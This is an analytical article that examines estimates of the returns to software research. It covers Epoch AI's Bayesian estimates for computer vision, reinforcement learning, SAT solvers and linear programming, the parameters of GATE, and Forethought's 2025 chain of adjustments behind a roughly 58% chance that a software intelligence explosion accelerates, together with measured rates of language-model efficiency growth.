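The computer vision programs sort photographs into categories. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, for example by rewarding it for points in a video game. A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and either finds values that make the whole formula true or proves that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs for faults. Linear programming minimizes or maximizes a quantity, such as the cost of a delivery plan, when that quantity and all the constraints are linear functions of the choices.

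Erdil and his colleagues measured research input by counting the people who wrote papers on each topic in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. For computer vision, they included only papers that the catalogue also classes as deep learning. The table shows the simple ratio of growth rates for each field. The doubling times for the number of authors follow from these ratios and the efficiency rates.

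| Field | What a more efficient program needs less of | Efficiency doubles every | Authors double every | Simple ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Computing power for training | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | Practice in the game | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | Running time | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | Running time | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 |

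The number of authors grew at similar rates in SAT solvers and linear programming, so the large gap between their ratios comes almost entirely from different rates of efficiency improvement. None of the four measures is quite what the threshold of one requires. Epoch AI points out that neither training efficiency nor sample efficiency, the measure used for reinforcement learning, translates directly into a number of AI researchers. Running time is closer to what the threshold requires, but SAT solvers do not do research.

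### Updating on a single data point

The Jones law with an allowance for luck has four unknowns: λ, β, the constant θ and the size of the random fluctuations. A single growth rate cannot determine all four, so Erdil and his colleagues used Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior distribution for the unknowns and gives more weight to the combinations that make the observed growth likely.

They chose a weak prior, with a median of one and a 90% interval from 0.08 to 12.7 for each of λ and β. The implied prior for r also has a median of one, with a 90% interval from 0.027 to 37.5, so before the update r is as likely to be above one as below it. The last column below interpolates between their published percentiles.

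| Field | Median r | 90% interval | Upper end divided by lower end | Chance that r exceeds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 | 0.027 to 37.5 | 1,400 | 50% |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 3 | about 90% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 8 | about 80% |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 5 | about 97% |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 13 | about 55% |

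One observation can narrow the range surprisingly far, and linear programming illustrates how. Solvers became about nine times faster in 20 years, and almost any value of r can reproduce that gain with the right starting speed. The next table assumes that λ is one, that luck plays no part and that the number of authors grows smoothly. Its growth rates are instantaneous annual rates.

| r | Efficiency growth needed at the start | Efficiency growth at the end | Typical starting growth under the prior |
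|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 538% | 3% | 2% |
| 1 | 18% | 8% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 3 | 7% | 15% | 22% |

Every row ends with the same ninefold gain, so a single average cannot distinguish between them, though yearly measurements could. The choice between the rows comes from the prior for the starting speed, which Erdil and his colleagues centred on r times the growth rate of the number of authors. At that speed, efficiency and research would already be growing in balance, and r would equal the simple ratio. If r were 0.33, growth would have to start more than 200 times faster than is typical under the prior, which gives such a fast start a probability of about 0.3%.

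The simple ratio is calculated from the data, but the assumption that r is probably close to it comes from the prior. Erdil and his colleagues acknowledge that the choice of starting speed is "quite significant". When progress is slower than the prior's typical speed, the update tends to lower the estimate of r, because it treats part of the shortfall as a result of diminishing returns.

The starting speed affects the estimate least in computer vision because the field grew so much. Over ten years, the table's rates amount to a gain in efficiency of about 10,000-fold and a nearly 600-fold increase in the number of authors. This growth helps to explain why computer vision has the narrowest interval. Linear programming has the widest, and the number of authors in that field increased only about fourfold.

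Assuming balanced growth can produce a large error. For Stockfish, the simple ratio, which relies on that assumption, was almost three times the estimate from the full record. Nobody could have detected the error with only one average growth rate.

The update is even less informative about λ and β separately. The median for λ is between 1.3 and 2.1 in all four fields, although duplicated effort should keep it at or below one. For computer vision, the 90% interval for λ still runs from 0.29 to 6.0. These medians are weak evidence for how sharply progress would speed up or slow down.

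### Two rates for computer vision

The intervals for r also leave out the uncertainty in each field's efficiency rate. For computer vision, two studies of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, estimated quite different rates.

Hernandez and Brown retrained well-known image classifiers and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. The most efficient model of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used published results to fit an equation relating a model's accuracy to its training compute, training data and year of publication. From the effects of compute and year, they calculated how quickly the compute needed for a given accuracy was falling.

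| | Hernandez and Brown | Erdil and Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2012 to 2019 | 2012 to 2022 |
| Compute requirement halves every | 16 months | 9 months |
| 95% interval | Not given | 4 to 25 months |
| Simple ratio, if authors double every 13 months | 0.8 | 1.45 |

The 16-month estimate is well within the 95% interval around the nine-month estimate, so the studies do not contradict each other. But the simple ratio is above one with one estimate and below one with the other. The ends of the 95% interval would give ratios of about 3.7 and 0.5, a wider range than the published 90% interval for r.

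Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the gap partly to AlexNet's low accuracy. An old design can reach an easy target with moderately more compute, but it might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, so hard targets make progress look faster. In their own calculations, the halving time falls from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to less than one month at 88%.

This cannot be the whole explanation. AlexNet's accuracy is about 63%, and near that level their figures still imply a halving time of less than eight months. Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target, the accuracy of the later network ResNet-50, and found a halving time of 17 months, no shorter than for AlexNet's accuracy.

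Retraining probably accounts for some of the difference, because an old design can benefit from newer methods. Hernandez and Brown believed that their AlexNet started from better initial settings than the original, which would make later progress look smaller. They also found that smoothing the schedule that controls how fast a network learns often raised the measured efficiency of newer models two- to fourfold. But AlexNet came within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data. If training had stopped there, the 44-fold gain would have been about 30-fold.

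Hernandez and Brown also compared, less thoroughly, the compute needed to run the finished models, which is the kind of efficiency the threshold of one applies to. This compute halved every 15 months at AlexNet's accuracy and every 13 months at ResNet-50's. With the same growth in the number of authors, the simple ratios are about 0.9 and 1.0. Computer vision is therefore weaker evidence for an r above one than the median of 1.44 suggests.

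Counting authors could instead bias the estimate downward, because many vision researchers switched to deep learning during the decade and the count includes each of them as an addition to the field. If the real research effort doubled only every two years, the nine-month rate would give a ratio of 2.7. Erdil and his colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of input, and they had too little data to test one choice against another.

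### Reinforcement learning and the choice of target

The rate for reinforcement learning comes from *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021). Sample efficiency is the inverse of the amount of experience a program needs to reach a given score. Dorner used published training curves for 57 Atari video games to find how many frames of play each method needed to match DQN, an influential program from 2015. The number of frames needed halved every 11 months.

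When Dorner used the scores of three later programs as the target instead of DQN's, the halving time ranged from 10 to 18 months. With the number of authors doubling every 18 months, the simple ratio would be 1.8 for a 10-month halving time and 1.0 for an 18-month one. Halving times varied more widely for simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, ranging from about 4 to 24 months.

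A developer may improve sample efficiency, and so need less play, by using a larger network or training on the same experience several times, but either change requires more computation. Such a gain is valuable for a robot that learns slowly in the real world, but it would not let a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers. Progress also depends on how much attention researchers give to sample efficiency. Two of the apparent advances of 2019 were essentially a 2017 method with different settings, which suggests that researchers had only begun to try hard to reduce the amount of experience needed.

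### SAT solvers and the interval above one

Of the four fields, SAT solvers have the highest estimated returns to research and the weakest measurement of efficiency. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer and solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

| | Old solvers | New solvers |
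|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 37 to 73 solved | 77 to 106 solved |
| 2019 computer | 71 to 93 solved | 188 to 195 solved |

New solvers on the old computer did slightly better than old solvers on the new one. Fichte and his colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, though they warned that this might not hold for other problems or solvers. They did not publish a rate at which running time fell, so Erdil and his colleagues inferred one by assuming that hardware speed had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, and that software had kept pace.

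That assumption may be far too generous. Doubling every two years gives about a thousandfold gain over two decades. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, the 2022 study by Thorsten Koch and colleagues that supplied the rate for linear programming found that hardware had made its solvers only about 20 times faster over a similar period. If SAT software only matched a twentyfold gain from hardware, its efficiency doubled every 4.6 years and the simple ratio falls from 4.17 to about 1.8. The true figure could be higher, since software contributed "at least" as much as hardware, but the experiment does not show by how much.

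Epoch AI wrote that none of the four findings was statistically significant, even though the 90% interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above one. The full paper doesn't explain this statement and contains no significance test for these fields. Its only caveat here is that a single observation leaves no way to check whether the model fits.

One possible explanation is the choice of test. A conventional two-sided test at the 5% level uses the 2.5th percentile, whereas the 90% interval starts at the 5th. Extrapolating from the published percentiles puts the 2.5th at about 0.9, just below one, so the SAT result narrowly misses significance under a two-sided test but would pass a one-sided test. The intervals for the other three fields all include one, so their results are not significant under either test.

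### Linear programming and a faster neighbour

Koch and his colleagues measured progress in linear programming more directly, by running old and new solvers on old and new machines. Better algorithms made the solvers about nine times faster, a doubling every 6.3 years. For mixed-integer problems, in which some variables must be whole numbers, the speedup from algorithms was about 50-fold, a doubling every 3.5 years.

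An older benchmark of mixed-integer problems showed much faster progress. Hernandez and Brown calculated from it that solver speed had doubled every 13 months for 21 years. The head of a company that sells solvers for these problems had designed the benchmark, and Hernandez and Brown noted his interest in showing large gains. But they thought a time limit on each problem made the older solvers look better than they were, which would understate progress.

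If the number of authors had doubled every 9.5 years in every case, these three rates would give simple ratios of 1.5, 2.7 and 8.8. The number of authors may have grown at different rates across the periods and problems, but with a spread this wide, an estimate for "optimization software" would depend heavily on which problems it covered.

Progress has continued since the data ended in 2018. *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (2026) describes a solver that runs on graphics processors. It solved 971 of 992 test problems to high accuracy and was about twice as fast as Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. Such gains are harder to divide between software and hardware, because part of the algorithm's advantage comes from a type of chip that the older solvers did not use.

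### From four fields to one parameter in GATE

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from the same institute, uses these estimates. It simulates how investment in AI leads to automation and growth, which fund more investment. Software in GATE follows the Jones law, with research spending in dollars as the input.

GATE's default for r is 1.25. Its documentation attributes this value to work by Erdil and his colleagues across several domains but does not give the derivation. The chess estimate and the four medians average 1.7, or 1.23 without SAT solvers.

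The documentation then takes λ from Stockfish, rounded to 0.4, and divides it by 1.25 to get a β of 0.32. Its range for β is 0.1 to 1. With λ at 0.4, r ranges from 4 down to 0.4, so the default estimate that r is above one is far from firm.

However, the simulation does not use 0.4 for λ. That figure describes the response to more research labour, whereas GATE's input is money. The documentation assumes that a 1% increase in spending raises labour input by only about 0.35%, and multiplies 0.4 by 0.35 to get 0.14. (The table of software parameters lists 0.0625 as the default and 0.14 as the lower bound, but the accompanying text and the matching table for hardware indicate that the two numbers have changed places.)

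Because β stays at 0.32, the return on spending is 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44. A doubling of cumulative labour yields 1.25 doublings of software, while spending has to grow much more for the same result. Davidson's 2023 model also used 1.25, but as the return on spending, so it predicts almost three times as much software progress from the same growth in budgets.

GATE also slows software progress as efficiency approaches a ceiling, which by default is 10,000 times the early 2025 level. When efficiency reaches 100 times that level, halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, it grows at half the rate that the Jones law alone would give.

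The return on labour, 1.25, is the figure to compare with one for a feedback loop on fixed hardware. It is not adjusted for the ceiling or for a shortage of computing power for experiments.

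## Forethought's two estimates of 2025

Two papers from the research organisation Forethought adjust r for a shortage of computing power for experiments. In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put r at roughly 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden gave a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Both papers rely mainly on Erdil and his colleagues' estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, and adjust it up and down to fit a world in which AI systems do the research. Some of these adjustments are based on measurements and others are guesses.

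### From 1.4 to a range of 1 to 4

Forethought considered computer vision closer to frontier AI than chess, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers or linear programming, and gave the estimates for those four areas less weight. It also mentioned a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI, which suggested that r for language models was at least as high as for vision.

As a further check, Forethought made its own estimate for algorithms in general. A survey of many classes of algorithm had found a median efficiency gain of 28% a year on problems with large datasets. For research input, Forethought used American figures from 1970 to 2014. Employment in computer programming grew about 12-fold, bachelor's degrees in computer science about 25-fold and master's degrees about 20-fold. These increases imply growth of about 7% a year, give or take a point or two, and 28 divided by 7 is 4. (Counting doublings,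 which the definition of r strictly requires, gives about 3.6.)

Forethought advised taking this figure with "an especially large grain of salt". Most programmers use algorithms rather than design them, and the figures leave out the rest of the world. But a poor measure of input could hardly bring the ratio below one by itself, since research effort would have had to grow more than 50,000-fold over those 44 years.

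The measure of output is a bigger worry. Rates of improvement differed widely between classes of algorithm, and better algorithms usually save proportionally more work on large problems than on small ones, so using a median for large datasets favours a high r. The calculation also assumes that efficiency and research were growing in balance. That assumption made the simple ratio for Stockfish almost three times too high, and an error of the same size here would reduce r to about 1.3.

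Forethought then gave two reasons to raise the estimates. First, gains in training efficiency multiply with gains from other sources, such as fine-tuning a model after its main training run, connecting it to tools, or making it produce text faster. Including these other gains might raise r by up to a factor of two. Second, better software makes models more capable as well as cheaper, which might plausibly raise r by another factor of two.

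Applying both factors in full to 1.4 would give 5.6. Forethought's best guess was about 1 to 4, but it gave no formula connecting this range to the individual estimates. It noted that the result would make software comparable to computer hardware, for which Davidson had earlier estimated an r of 5 to 7.

### How fixed hardware halves the range

All these estimates come from a period when computing power was growing fast, so they may overstate researchers' contribution by including progress that extra hardware made possible. Each new generation of hardware may also have led to more easy discoveries, because researchers could look for algorithms that work only at scales that were previously too expensive, and this would stop if hardware were fixed.

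Forethought also listed ways around the problem. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Researchers can learn from small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. A vast automated workforce could check each experiment for errors beforehand, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and analyse the results more thoroughly than people have time to. It could also concentrate on prompting and fine-tuning, which need less compute.

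After weighing these points, Forethought halved its range to about 0.5 to 2. The lower end applies if progress requires large experiments, and the upper end applies if methods that need little compute can achieve a great deal. The factor of two is a judgement. Forethought said it was still an open question whether growing hardware had made past advances possible, including the transformer architecture behind today's language models.

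A value of one is exactly in the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale. Forethought nevertheless called a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely". It also inferred that acceleration is more likely if full automation arrives early, because returns worsen as software improves.

### What counts as a doubling of software

The August paper replaces the overall judgement with a chain of separate adjustments. It also changes the definition of r to include the effect of fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden write research input as a combination of labour L and compute for experiments C:

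I = L^α C^(1−α)

The exponent α is the share of research input that labour accounts for, and they set it at 0.5. If C is constant and L grows in proportion to software, the feedback loop accelerates when λα exceeds β. They therefore define

r = λα/β

This r is adjusted for compute, and its threshold is still one. The formula assumes that more labour can always make up for scarce compute, although doing so takes more and more labour.

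Both estimates measure software by the number of parallel copies of an AI researcher that a fixed amount of compute can run. An improvement that halves the compute needed to run each copy is one doubling of software. An improvement that makes each copy more capable also counts as a doubling if it speeds up AI progress as much as doubling the number of copies would.

Davidson and Houlden count two benefits when a developer doubles training efficiency and uses the gain to train a better model with the same hardware. The better model does more useful work per unit of running compute, which they express as N doublings. The improvement also reduces the compute needed to run a model of that quality by a factor of the square root of two, which is half a doubling. One doubling of training efficiency is therefore worth N + 0.5 doublings of software.

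Small machine-learning experiments imply that N is about 1.7 doublings in total, and studies of differences in human productivity imply about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden gave more weight to the experiments and chose 2 for N.

In an online discussion of the paper, one reader doubted that this conversion makes sense for very capable systems, since perhaps no number of ordinary researchers could do what a much more intelligent one can. Davidson replied that the conversion only has to work for small steps. If making researchers slightly more able speeds up progress as much as tripling their number would, each further step in ability can count as another tripling in the model. This assumes that extra copies never stop being useful. Davidson agreed that this is unrealistic for literal copies, but thought it reasonable if most of the "copies" represent greater ability and each step in ability remains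 as valuable as the last.

During the discussion, Davidson also checked the size of the conversion against a survey of researchers at AI companies and another analyst's estimate of the compute that separates weaker experts from stronger ones. The median assumptions imply that training a model with ten times the effective compute speeds up research fourfold, while the check gave a factor of only 2.2. Davidson said this might mean that the paper gives capability too much weight, but noted that part of the gap comes from different assumptions about how developers would use the extra compute. Taken at face value, a factor of 2.2 would reduce the value of a doubling in training efficiency from 2 doublings of software to about 1.1.

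### The chain from 1.4 to 1.2

| Adjustment | Calculation | r after the step | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Starting point | 1.4 | Statistical estimate |
| More capable models | × 2 | 2.8 | Small experiments and productivity studies |
| Post-training improvements | × 1.45 | 4 | Judgement |
| Less growth in compute for experiments | × 0.75 | 3 | Judgement |
| Fixed scale of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 | Two measured rates for computer vision |
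| Worsening returns by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 | Measured rate of progress and a guess about the limit |

The two increases multiply r by 2.9, and the three reductions then cut the result by about 70%, so the final value is close to the starting value.

Davidson and Houlden justify the factor of 1.45 by pointing to fine-tuning, prompting and the programs that connect models to tools. OpenAI used such techniques to develop o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers. Davidson and Houlden chose a modest increase because they thought these techniques might soon run into diminishing returns unless the underlying model improved, but they cite no measurement for its size. The adjustment counts the gains from post-training but not the people who produced them. If that workforce grew faster than the number of vision researchers, 1.45 is too high.

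Davidson and Houlden reduced the figure from 4 to 3 to allow for an end to growth in compute for experiments. They considered a larger cut unnecessary because the most informative experiments use about as much compute as a leading model. Leading models have grown along with the hardware, so researchers cannot run many more of these experiments than before.

Their own equations show what the cut assumes. With steady growth, the ratio of software growth to labour growth in the historical record equals

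r × [1 + ((1 − α)/α) × g_C/g_L]

where g_C and g_L are the growth rates of experimental compute and research labour. With α at 0.5, the part in square brackets is 1 + g_C/g_L. Reducing r from 4 to 3 therefore implies that useful experimental compute grew only a third as fast as the number of researchers. If the two grew equally fast, this step should reduce r to 2. The raw amount of compute has grown much faster than that, so the milder cut depends on the argument that most of the increase went into making experiments larger.

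Davidson and Houlden next adjust for algorithms that could be discovered only on larger hardware. They compare Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time, for a fixed level of accuracy in image recognition, with the nine-month estimate behind the 1.4. They attribute the difference to the changing scale of hardware and multiply r by 9/16.

This factor comes from measurements, but they may not measure the effect in question. Chance or differences between the two studies' methods could also explain the gap. Davidson and Houlden point out that holding accuracy fixed does not hold the scale of hardware fixed, because the hardware needed to reach a given accuracy shrinks over time. They expected progress at a fixed hardware scale to be slightly faster.

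Last, Davidson and Houlden estimate how far returns will have worsened by 2030. They assume that software can still improve tenfold ten times, and that r falls steadily from 1.7 to zero over those ten gains, or by 0.17 with each one. They allow for three such gains by 2030, which lowers r by about 0.5.

Epoch AI measured a tenfold gain in efficiency about every two years, which would give two or three such gains by 2030. The figure of three seems to include some help from AI before full automation. If automation came at the end of 2027 and efficiency had grown only at the measured rate, r would still be about 1.5.

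The assumed limit is also lower here than elsewhere in the paper. The main simulation starts after automation with a median of 11 orders of magnitude remaining before the limit, and a variant that starts earlier has 14. If three of those 14 are used up by the time of automation, r falls from 1.7 to about 1.3 instead of 1.2.

### Changing one or two factors

The table below repeats the chain of steps with different choices. It treats the last step as a 30% reduction because the amount subtracted is proportional to r.

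| Change | Final r |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 |
| Value capability at 1.7, as the experiments suggest | 1.0 |
| Value capability at 2.5, as the productivity studies suggest | 1.5 |
| Leave out post-training improvements | 0.8 |
| Assume experimental compute grew as fast as research labour | 0.8 |
| Leave out the correction for hardware scale | 2.1 |
| Leave out the worsening of returns by 2030 | 1.7 |
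| Value capability at 1.7 and assume experimental compute grew as fast as labour | 0.7 |
| Value capability at 2.5 and leave out the correction for hardware scale | 2.7 |

Any one of several reasonable changes is enough to lower r to the threshold or below it. For example, using only the machine-learning experiments, which Davidson and Houlden trusted more, gives an r of almost exactly one.

The starting value is uncertain too. Even if every adjustment were exactly right, the published 90% interval for computer vision, 0.82 to 2.42, would become roughly 0.7 to 2.1.

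### A 58% chance of acceleration

Davidson and Houlden express their uncertainty by dividing and multiplying the median by three, which gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They use a log-uniform distribution, in which equal ratios are equally likely. For example, r is as likely to lie between 0.4 and 1.2 as between 1.2 and 3.6. Values outside the range have no probability at all. The chance that r exceeds one is the share of the range above one on a logarithmic scale:

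ln(3.6/1) / ln(3.6/0.4) = 1.28/2.20 ≈ 0.58

They round this to 60% and say that progress will "probably" accelerate after the initial jump from automation. The factor of three is a judgement, but it has little effect on the result, since a factor of two would give 63% and a factor of five 56%. The median matters far more. With the same factor of three, a median of 0.8 would reduce the chance to 40%, and a median of 1.7 would raise it to 74%.

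The 58% therefore follows mainly from the view that r is slightly above one. It also applies only to the moment of full automation. Because r falls as software improves, a process that starts with r at 1.2 stops accelerating after a sixth of the distance to the limit, or just under two orders of magnitude out of 11.

### Counting efficiency alone

Converting capability into copies is among the most speculative steps, so Davidson and Houlden also estimate r in an appendix using only the compute needed to run models. They start again from 1.4, the figure for training efficiency, and ask how much of each training gain also reduces that compute.

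The answer depends on where the gain comes from. A 2022 DeepMind study, known as the Chinchilla paper, found that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. If a better design allows a model to be half the size, running it takes half as much computation. Training it takes a quarter as much, because the model needs half the computation for each piece of data and half as much data. Training efficiency has then doubled twice but running efficiency only once, so r would be half as large, or 0.7. Other improvements reduce the computation for training and running equally and would leave r at 1.4. Davidson and Houlden chose about 1.

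Davidson and Houlden then raised this estimate to between 1 and 2 to account for methods that make a finished model cheaper to run. These methods include training a small model to imitate a large one, sending easy tasks to smaller models, removing unneeded parts of a network, storing its numbers less precisely, and reusing earlier calculations. They concluded that r was still fairly likely to exceed 1 and called the result broadly consistent with their main estimate of 1.2.

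However, this calculation leaves out the main chain's three reductions, for the end of growth in experimental compute, the fixed scale of hardware and the worsening of returns by 2030. The comparable figure in the main chain is therefore 4, the value before those reductions, rather than 1.2. Applying the reductions to the range of 1 to 2 gives about 0.3 to 0.6.

The reductions might be smaller for running costs, since many of the methods above need few large experiments, but they would have to be much smaller to keep r above one across most of the range. On the paper's assumptions, the case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on counting greater capability as extra copies.

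### From r to years of progress

Davidson and Houlden's model begins when a developer can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. They estimate that this immediately makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. The estimate draws on several methods, including a survey of five researchers, whose answers implied speed-ups of 10 or 28 times depending on how the question was asked. They chose a value below most of these results because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier improvements.

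The simulation repeatedly draws r, p, the initial speed-up and the distance to the limit at random from their ranges. The parameter p equals λα and replaces λ in the formula for how doubling times change. Its median is 0.3. Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6 but say they know of no good evidence for its value.

Forethought assumes that, before automation, software doubled every three months and accounted for half of all AI progress, and extra compute accounted for the other half. Because the simulation holds compute fixed, matching three years of overall progress takes six years' worth of software progress at the earlier pace.

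| AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

It is a coincidence that the 57% is close to the 58% chance that r exceeds one. With every parameter at its median, the published equations give about 4.4 years of progress in the first year. The pace peaks after about five months at only a third faster than at the start, so most of the gain comes from the initial eightfold speed-up.

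If r starts at 0.8, with everything else unchanged, the first year still produces about two years of progress. Halving the initial speed-up from eight to four instead gives about 2.4 years. The forecast therefore depends about as much on the initial speed-up from automated researchers as on the returns to software research.

Ten years of progress in one year is much harder to reach, because the limit must be distant and r must stay high for a long time. Davidson and Houlden considered this possible but unlikely.

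They also tested two changes to the model. In the first, developers use part of each improvement to shorten training runs, so that training keeps pace with faster research, and the results hardly change. The second begins before full automation and lets AI's contribution grow over five years. Since it simulates the intervening progress directly, it omits the reduction for worsening returns and starts with a median r of 1.7. The chance of at least three years of progress in one year rises only slightly, to 59%, but the chance of at least ten years rises to 32%.

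### The dispute over formality

In the same online discussion, another reader argued that the model was far more detailed than the evidence for its inputs could justify. The reader worried that a paper of about 40 pages, with equations and a random simulation, could persuade people that its forecast rested on more than a series of guesses, especially those who saw the headline results but never worked through the estimates behind them.

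The main example was the limit on software. Davidson and Houlden guess, for instance, that fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm might make learning 3 to 30 times more efficient. The reader asked why the figure could not be 300 or three million, since known physical limits hardly rule out either. The reader also noted that half the inputs to the initial speed-up were guesses by five employees of AI companies, and found no justification for the assumed returns to parallel labour.

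Davidson replied that the model is very simple, just four lines of code. The paper is long because it approaches each input from several angles, and leaving some out would have made the estimates worse. An explicit model also lets readers see what follows from the assumptions and substitute their own. The paper gives its main results to one significant figure and says the exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted".

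Davidson largely accepted the criticism of the limit. The figures for it came from asking knowledgeable people to guess, and Davidson agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in the simulation. Davidson also added qualifications to the paper and removed "exactly" from a description of it as a forecast of exactly how big the explosion would be. An earlier draft had more warnings, but reviewers found them excessive.

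Another participant had found an addition error in the separate guesses, as their upper ends added up to 14 orders of magnitude beyond human learning, not 12. The simulation used an upper end of 10 orders of magnitude. When Davidson raised it to 16, the chance of at least three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of at least ten years of progress rose by about ten percentage points.

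This test supports both sides, because the more modest forecast does not depend much on the least certain input but the more dramatic one does. Writing out the chain of factors for r lets a reader who rejects one factor replace it and recalculate, which the March paper's single judgement does not allow. But readers may mistake the six numbered steps for six pieces of evidence. Two of the five adjustments have no measurement behind them, and the other three use measurements of something slightly different.

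## The measured growth rates behind estimates for language models

Forethought's calculation starts from image classifiers, but the systems that might take over AI research are language models. Researchers usually estimate r for language models by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Neither rate is well known, and central estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of about 25.

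Studies express these rates as halving times, percentages or yearly multiples. The rates are easier to compare in log points a year, the natural logarithm of the factor by which a quantity grows in a year. A quantity that doubles every year grows by 0.69 log points, one that triples by 1.10, and one that grows tenfold by 2.30.

### Training compute for a given performance

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) provided the standard figure for several years. It fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the training compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a decline of 0.99 log points a year, with an interval of 0.58 to 1.85. A recalculation on updated data, which Epoch AI cites in a 2026 review, gave the same central estimate but a wider interval of 0.41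 to 4.16 log points a year.

The figure is now mostly of historical interest. Its data end before the first reasoning models and cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

A second measurement uses a fixed target, the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) states that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match that loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is 0.94 log points a year, close to the older estimate. The paper gives no source or uncertainty interval for the figure, and GPT-2 is very small by current standards.

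Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found slower progress at small scale. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10^19 operations of training compute, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 0.63 log points a year, with about two thirds of that coming from data.

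Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models mattered little. Much of it made very large training runs possible by keeping them stable and within memory limits, and small-scale experiments don't measure that benefit. They also suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Most studies assume that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested this by retraining older designs with and without particular innovations. They compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one item at a time. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

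The advantage therefore grew about fourfold while compute grew thirtyfold. If that pattern continued and the largest training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, the transformer's lead over the LSTM would widen by about 0.6 log points a year even without new ideas. A study that ignored the effect of scale would attribute the widening lead to steady new discoveries.

Extrapolating to the largest training runs, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or 0.80 log points a year. Changes whose benefit depends on scale supplied a factor of about 2,700. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this leaves a factor of only 2.6 from everything else, or 0.09 log points a year. Most of the total came from the switch to transformers and the better balance between model size and training data from the Chinchilla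 paper.

The result matters for a software feedback loop because fixed hardware would prevent training runs from growing as they have. But 0.09 underestimates how fast software would have improved on a fixed stock of chips. It leaves out all the benefit of any innovation that works better at larger scale, including the part available at small scale. For example, the transformer was already 6.3 times as efficient in one of the smaller experiments. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the same study as finding gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, or 0.41 and 0.92 log points.

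The conclusion also depends on a very long extrapolation, from experiments that used at most 10^18 operations, and fewer than 10^17 for the LSTM, to runs of about 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues took their figure for the effect of better data from other studies and left out post-training.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale-dependent innovations weaken the case for an explosion but argues that the effect is probably small. In an invented example, a design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 operations and by a factor of four at 10^25. A company that adopts the design at the larger scale and compares it with its previous method at that scale records a fourfold gain, none of which comes from later growth in compute. If the company repeats such comparisons every few months, compute has little time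 to grow between them, so little of the measured progress comes from increases in scale. Davidson is guessing that companies work this way and asks them to publish the measurements. The argument also gives less support to estimates based on public data, which compare models many years apart.

### The cost of running a model

All these figures describe training. The number of AI researchers that fixed hardware can run depends on inference efficiency, for which the evidence is more recent and much more limited. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, with open-weight models. Excluding the effect of better hardware, about 1.3-fold a year, the cost fell 3.22-fold a year, or 1.17 log points (90% interval 0.43 to 1.91).

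Tadepalli treats this as the closest available measure of the right quantity but notes that it relies on a few models released between April 2024 and November 2025. Uncorrected prices for a fixed level of capability have fallen far faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, partly because of changes in pricing.

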